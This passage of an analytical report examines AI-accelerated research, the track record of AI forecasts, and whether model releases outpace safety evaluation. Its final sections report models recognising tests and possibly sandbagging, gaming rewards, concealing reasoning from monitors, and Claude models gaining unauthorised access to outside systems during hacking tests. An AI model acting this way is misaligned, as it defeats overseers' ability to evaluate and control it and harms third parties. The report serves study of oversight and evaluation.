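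Better experiments could settle some of this. METR (2026) notes that few good benchmarks exist for AI research, and most lack a human score or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. An AI system might do well on the benchmarks' simplified problems but be unable to improve a leading company's highly refined methods. Comparing researchers who work with and without AI would be a more direct test, but METR considers such a study very hard to run accurately.

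### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

METR calculated a sevenfold acceleration for OpenAI's pretraining loss, a much sharper break than the one in Anthropic's index. OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of this acceleration, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. GovAI reports that by September, OpenAI's systems were routinely doing research tasks that would take its staff days.

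The size of the break may depend partly on how models divide text into tokens. thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model has an average loss about 11% higher, such as 0.89 instead of 0.80. An uncorrected change would therefore make the slow years after GPT-4 look slower than they were. The ratio of seven would then be too high, though the steep fall in 2026 would remain if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer all year.

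Pachocki expects the larger effect of AI on pretraining to come later. After OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics, he argued that a similar rush of advances in pretraining research could come as soon as 2027, partly because people in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He also points out that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This matters because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method may take weeks on many chips.

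Such an avalanche might not last. If people have overlooked only a limited number of simple insights, AI could find most of them in a year, and loss would then fall more slowly. In the simple model, r would be high for a while and then much lower. To sustain the acceleration, each better model would have to find insights that the previous one could not, and find them at an increasing rate.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its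 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Two economists writing for METR (2026) warn that people define it in very different ways and that this has caused a lot of confusion. The Indian Express, for example, uses the term for a system that designs its successor without human involvement, whereas Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant AI that helps build the next model. The company may also have learned something new in November.

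Both statements could also be true of the same company. When research gets harder as a field advances, a company needs more effort each year to keep the same pace. Google DeepMind could therefore owe much of its recent progress to AI and still be improving at the same rate as before. We can infer from an unchanged trend that AI has not outweighed the growing difficulty, but not how much AI contributed.

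The figures for the three companies measure different things. METR's figure for Anthropic compares progress on an index with the previous trend, OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, and Google DeepMind compares another internal index with its own past values. Nobody has published the same measure for all three. Microsoft took a step toward a common measure by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, which Microsoft, as quoted by thezvi, places close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

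### Telling a temporary rise from a self-sustaining loop

A twofold acceleration could be a temporary rise or the start of a runaway loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a quantity similar to the reproduction number of a disease, the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow with each development cycle, and below 1 they fade. The paper shows that a system can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid below it.

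Telling a one-time improvement in productivity from a self-sustaining loop therefore depends on whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If AI tools have brought a one-time improvement, the company should make about the same amount of progress in 2027, or less if other gains run out. In a self-sustaining loop, it might make three or four years' worth at the old rate. One more year may not be enough to tell, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was based on about a year of data and includes both a steady doubling and a near-tripling.

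Researchers could test whether the loop sustains itself with a method Epoch AI used in April 2026. Epoch AI fitted straight lines, hyperbolic curves and other curves to four measures of capability, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. The model with r above 1 produces a hyperbolic curve, so if the loop sustains itself, a hyperbolic curve should gradually predict better than a straight line. A good fit would not be enough evidence, because three of the four measures already showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, and human researchers had developed those models. Researchers would also have to rule out faster growth in computing power and spending, as METR did for training compute at Anthropic.

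A company could test the loop more directly by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, giving them equal computing power, and comparing how much each group improves training efficiency. Repeating this with several generations of models would show whether each index point adds more than 15% to research productivity. The test would be most useful if the company measured finished improvements instead of lines of code or staff impressions.

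If AI researchers produce more and more good ideas while experiments wait longer for computing power, that is a sign that the loop is approaching a bottleneck. A company would then gain more from buying chips than from running more AI researchers. If results per experiment keep rising instead, AI may be compensating for the shortage by choosing better experiments, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's model where thinking can replace computing power.

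GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, because the leader's automated researchers would improve faster than its rivals'. If the gap between companies with similar computing power widened on a shared measure, that would also be evidence of such a feedback loop. If rivals keep catching up within months, either the loop is weak or its discoveries spread too quickly to benefit one company alone.

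Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast capabilities improve and how companies divide their research spending. With several years of these figures, outsiders could estimate r while research is being automated, instead of inferring it from a period when people did nearly all the research.

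## How often jumps have come and who foresaw them

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps, and old forecasts show how well people have anticipated progress in AI. These are separate questions, because people can foresee a jump or be surprised by continuous progress.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers found 63 events that put at least one trend ten years or more ahead of schedule. In ten cases the lead was over a century, and the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt about it. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit weight of explosive. About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this kind,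 and these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

The true frequency is probably lower, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered around ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, and have not finished investigating about fifty of them. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that this heavily skews the sample towards large discontinuities, and treats the count as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate. Its author counted 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author thinks may still be too high.

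The size of a jump depends heavily on the shape of the expected trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend followed by the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison. Likewise, someone who expects AI progress to keep accelerating will see fewer jumps in the same data than someone who expects a straight line.

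What a trend measures also matters. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Six trends are very few, but the difference suggests that jumps should be more common on single AI benchmarks than on broad measures of usefulness.

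Some jumps happen when a technology crosses a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed did not affect this record until one could fly the whole way. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

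AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was results in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, starting the deep-learning boom. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the contest's trend, though that trend was only two years old. Because the study counted only jumps of ten years or more, it provides little evidence about the much smaller ones that AI forecasters argue about.

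### The 2025 survey of 421 forecasters

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expected rapid progress and worried about it. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

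| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

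OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. The model raised the best score on SWE-Bench to 71.7% and the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement, so they already knew about the largest single jump in the table.

Forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. According to Epoch AI, some of them noted that the benchmark looked hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might draw attention to their models' hacking ability. This second group may have correctly anticipated AI's progress but misjudged what companies would report.

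The forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-Bench. Several argued that companies train specifically for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they are partway up. They were only a few months early, since according to Clark the best score had reached 93.9% by spring 2026.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish much, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. The biological forecast missed because forecasters did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was one of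 two ways to reach the higher level. The other was to help an expert invent a new threat. Many forecasters doubted that a model could do this, and Epoch AI thinks they were right.

Revenue forecasts were further off. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many forecasters assumed would have produced at most $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. However, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

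People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that the group's staff, three of whom finished in the top 41, predicted Cybench well but overestimated progress on SWE-Bench or RE-Bench. The year's scores therefore gave little evidence about which longer-term view is right.

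### Experts who expected less

The AI Digest's respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI, and less optimistic groups have made larger errors. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers against events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents predicted dates for 32 milestones. Of the twelve that Alexander could grade as early or late, they were too optimistic about six and too pessimistic about the other six. The 2022 respondents answered the same questions, and all nine milestones that AI had reached came earlier than they expected, eight of them before the start of their 90% range.

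AI had already reached some of those milestones when the researchers answered, so they may have misread the questions. But ChatGPT reached five others about three months after the survey, and the median forecasts for those had been four to ten years. Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept to their original dates.

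The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar error in late 2025. Its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, about five years ahead of the forecast. The institute had earlier found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

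This result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different ones between them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The forecast was probably too low, but the test was too small to show by how much.

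The panel's later forecasts for 2026 have been more accurate on a measure with an established trend. In spring, the experts forecast 3.4-hour software tasks, and Mythos came within 18 minutes of that before the survey closed. More than half of the year remained, so this forecast was probably also too low, though by much less. The AI Digest has also collected 2026 forecasts on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, which it can grade once the year is over.

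### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as two separate skills, because an attacker has to find a flaw and then write code to exploit it.

The evidence for a jump in exploit writing is good. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into an index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

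Some observers had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. They relied partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The models' scores differed more on newer, harder benchmarks.

The trend line is only a little over a year old, so it may have been about to steepen anyway. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. If the pace has doubled, a gain that would have taken seven months at the old pace would take three and a half at the new one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that results varied by test, with continued improvement in contests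 where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden text, and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

The case for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to use them for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used networking tool, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

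People who worked with these tools were therefore less surprised than others. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or even years. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gives a 50% chance that they have. He suggests that observers had been "sleeping on" AI and hacking, and that Mythos alerted them to things that were already becoming true.

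No forecast from before April seems to have put the next model half a year ahead of the trend line. The general direction was easier to predict. Cybench scores had beaten the AI Digest forecast by 20 points only a few months earlier, and someone who noticed could have expected scores to beat forecasts again.

### The wave of solved mathematics problems

AI's progress in mathematics surprised experts more than its progress in hacking. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said AI was at about the level of contest problems. Alberto notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946. OpenAI announced ten more results in August and released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis,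 a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than for 1992 to 2025 combined. At the average rate of those 34 years, mathematicians would have needed more than 34 years to resolve as many, so the field was at least 33 years ahead of its trend. At the pace of the best earlier year, when they resolved four, it would have taken eight years. On either comparison this is by far the largest departure from a trend among the three cases, and on the first it would count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

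However, this is a jump in mathematical output, which depends on how many problems someone tries as well as on how able the system is. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems. That is around 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the company mostly used a single prompt and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing.

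A made-up example shows how this can turn gradual improvement into a jump. Suppose the success rate on such a list doubled every three months for a year, from 0.4% to 6%. A company that ran the whole list every quarter would have found roughly 15, 30, 60, 120 and then 240 solutions, while one that ran it only at the end would have published 240 solutions in a day.

At least part of the surprise at OpenAI's August results came from an ability that existing models already had but nobody had tested. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after the announcement, other people gave one of the problems to two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both solved it in an ordinary chat window. The people who tried this already knew that the problem was within reach of AI, which may have affected which problem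 they picked.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 of Erdős's open problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A 3% score sounds like a failure, but the same result would have sounded like a breakthrough in a news report that mentioned only the two solved problems.

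Until recently, AI had solved no famous open problems, so there was no steady trend to follow. The Atlantic flight of 1919 may be a good comparison. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, but this didn't show in the list of open problems until some systems could do what no human had managed. Progress on increasingly hard exam questions was visible throughout, and the AI Digest forecasters predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. However, they had no way to predict from a score of 40% when AI would prove its first famous theorem.

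Most forecasts of that kind were far too late. In Grace's surveys, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. By then OpenAI had proved a weaker version. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered that result "complete science fiction". It shocked specialists in October, but seems to have changed the November forecasts for the full problem too little.

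Tao made one of the best forecasts and one of the worst. In 2025 he predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. He reasoned that AI could attempt far more problems than people can, and this is close to what OpenAI did in October. That same month, according to Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, he guessed that AI would need until about 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He foresaw how many solutions would come from trying everything, but he expected the hardest problems to take much longer.

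The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, made a vaguer forecast in 2000, that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematics during the next century. He was right, but a forecast covering a hundred years would have been little help to a student choosing a career.

### The November scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

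Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. Epoch AI scored the model at 174 on its index, five points above the previous record, and reported eight days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

The trend line stood at 162 in early June and was rising by 14 points a year, so it would have reached about 168 by the day of the release. Fable 5.2 was six points above that, or about five months ahead of the trend. In June, the 90% range for a new record was 159 to 167. If that range rose with the line, its upper end was about 173 in November and Fable 5.2 was just above it, which makes the lead unusual but not extraordinary.

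It could also be the start of a steeper trend. Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend line in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points more five months later. That is nearly 28 points a year, twice the old rate and about the rate METR estimated for progress inside Anthropic. Two releases from one company are weak evidence of a steeper trend, although the tie with OpenAI makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 is a fluke.

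The best public forecast for November was the trend line, which was too low. A few days before the release, METR had concluded that progress at Anthropic had doubled, but its staff had seen unreleased models. People who expected AI to speed up its own development had predicted an acceleration of some kind but gave no figure for the index in November.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Before September 2024, the index was rising by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives an expected score of about 145, which would put Fable 5.2 nearly five years ahead of the trend.

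### Missed jumps and underestimated trends

The errors in these forecasts are much larger than most of the jumps:

| Achievement | Forecast | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Expert panel, late 2025 | End of 2030 | Around the end of 2025 |
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | AI researchers, 2022 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Forecasters, November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 |

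These forecasters were wrong by five to eleven years, while Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 were five to seven months ahead of their trends. Most of the surprise would have remained even if every model had matched its trend exactly. The usual mistake has been to underestimate how far a fast trend would go, often by not extending it at all, as with Cybench and in the 2022 survey.

Revenue forecasters did extend a growth rate, but growth then sped up. In mathematics, the best-known measure before 2026 was a benchmark. People predicted its scores well but did not know what those scores meant for open problems, and extending the trend more accurately would not have corrected that error.

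Practical impact can also change greatly while an index rises smoothly, as Wiblin points out about hacking. So a forecaster who predicts the index correctly can still be badly wrong about the practical effects.

In mathematics, researchers could tell gradual improvement from a sudden leap by testing every new model on the 68 Erdős problems at the same cost. If the score rises from 3% to 6%, 12% and 25% over several releases, the surge in solutions came from a steady gain that few people were measuring. If it rises from 3% to 60% in a single release, the model's ability itself jumped. Researchers would have to do this soon, because later models may learn the solutions from published papers.

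## Whether release runs ahead of safety understanding

A company that cannot predict what its next model will do has to test it to find out. Critics say that companies now release models faster than anyone learns to evaluate them. That broad claim is hard to check, but three narrower questions are easier: how the time needed for testing compares with the time between releases, whether the tests still measure what they should, and whether a company called a model safe because it understood the model or because the model was too weak to do much harm.

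Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders criticise them. Other companies may have the same problems and publish less about them.

### How a company decides to release a model

Before a release, developers run capability tests to check whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They often switch off the model's safeguards for these tests to see the most it can do. A low score is reassuring only if the testers used good prompts and tools. Otherwise a customer may later bring out an ability the company missed.

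Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do. Developers put it in invented situations where it could cheat, deceive someone or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does. Good results do not offset a worrying capability. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reports Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview could be its best-aligned model yet and also the one whose failures would be most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less.

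Developers also monitor models during training and use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both checks that block an action before it takes effect and later searches of the records. Blocking can prevent harm, but the checks have to be fast, and they interrupt legitimate work if they are too sensitive. A later search can be more thorough, but the harm may already have happened.

The company then combines all this evidence in a risk report. In the part of its August report on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knows about are unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

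In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that the company's safety policy calls for a risk report every three to six months and lets its leaders and board veto big advances in capability. A model can therefore come out between two reports. Outsiders may review the reports, but Anthropic does not need their approval to release a model. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time, so thezvi thinks the policy depends mostly on trust.

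### How long a verdict takes

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have taken between one and three months to appear:

| What METR reviewed | Date of Anthropic's report | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 4 weeks |
| Automated research, in the February risk report | February 2026 | 8 May | Over 2 months |
| Misalignment, in the August risk report | 14 August 2026 | 20 October | Nearly 10 weeks |
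| Automated research, in the August risk report | 14 August 2026 | 5 November | 12 weeks |

Anthropic spent some of that time checking the drafts, so METR's own analysis was quicker than the table suggests. But the reports relied on older evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had finished training two more, known as Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In 16 weeks, the best models gain about 4 points on the Epoch index at the usual rate of 14 points a year, or nearly 9 at twice that rate.

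METR knew about the newer models because its staff had been working inside Anthropic until the end of October. Its private knowledge was therefore much less out of date than its public verdict. These dates also don't show how quickly Anthropic runs its own pre-release tests, which may be much faster.

A developer can also hold evidence of a safety problem for months without noticing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a batch of records, where the company found the fourth case in August. The incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Between the incident and its discovery, METR published two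 reviews concerning Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### Tests that a model recognises

Even a quick test is of little use if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release or avoid closer monitoring.

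The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Good results from the tests may therefore be much weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. The figure does not show that the results were wrong, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

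Suppose a model completes 10,000 alignment tests without misbehaving. If the tests are like real use, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests) puts the true rate of misbehaviour below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the model detected that it was being tested in 96% of the tests and behaved better as a result, only the other 400 are informative, and the rate could be as high as 0.75%. Even those 400 may not be informative, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

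The comparison with real use matters more than the 96%. A model that suspected a test just as often while working for customers would have the same reason to behave well there. Mistaking real life for a test can also be dangerous. In the four hacking incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in Anthropic's early analysis, one possible cause was the models' tendency to explain away evidence against their initial assumptions. More realistic tests would make test awareness less of a problem, but testers also have to make sure that the model cannot reach anything real.

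Some safety tests would mislead even if no model ever recognised that it was being tested. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, gives the example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct people in danger towards help. Scores can also change with the order of the answer options. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

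The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field led by Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar conclusion about the industry as a whole. It found that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Companies can also catch problems after the tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass the audit but still be caught by monitoring. But much of today's monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reach their decisions.

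### Safe because weak

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) attributes the change to the hacking incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of the new rating.

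Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

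This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion after hearing from the company.

A made-up example shows how much safety can depend on a model's lack of capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be capable of succeeding, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%, which is fifty times as high. The increase would probably be larger in practice, because a more capable model would also be better at getting past safeguards.

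METR has relied on this argument before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly because those models had limited abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) also agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found its own later tests of the model more convincing, along with the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

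For AI research, this argument may not hold much longer. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold, which the company described in August as a doubling of the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. It said then that it had not reached the threshold but was less sure of this than before. In November METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days later Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

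It is reasonable to call a model safe because it is too weak to do harm. Evaluators can tell that a model cannot carry out a month-long plan even if they don't know how it works. But this conclusion doesn't apply to stronger models, and it could be wrong from the start if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. A conclusion based on knowing why a model behaves well might still hold for the next model. However, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on near-term safety work than on fully explaining its models.

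### Models in use before release

A model can do harm before the public hears of it. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June. By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased successor to Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE, they used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

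Anthropic considers its customers' use of its models less likely to cause a catastrophe than its own use. In its earlier risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how a model with broad access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. An internal copy may be writing the next model's training code, which a customer's copy normally cannot reach, and may also be speeding up the research that produces that model.

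Anthropic reviews models before staff use them internally, and outsiders have had some access to internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The exercise was a pilot, and several generations of models have followed.

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the article, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources worried that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get round safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or offer explanations meant to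 satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, as some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected.

According to Daily Sabah, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe just because only staff can use it, and that the company might delay or withhold releases even at a financial loss. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

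Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and those who speak to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, they may have seen test results that outsiders have not. David Robinson, who has since resigned from OpenAI, led the writing of the safety reports it published with each major launch. He has made a similar complaint under his own name. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction but thinks the companies fall short even on more ordinary risks.

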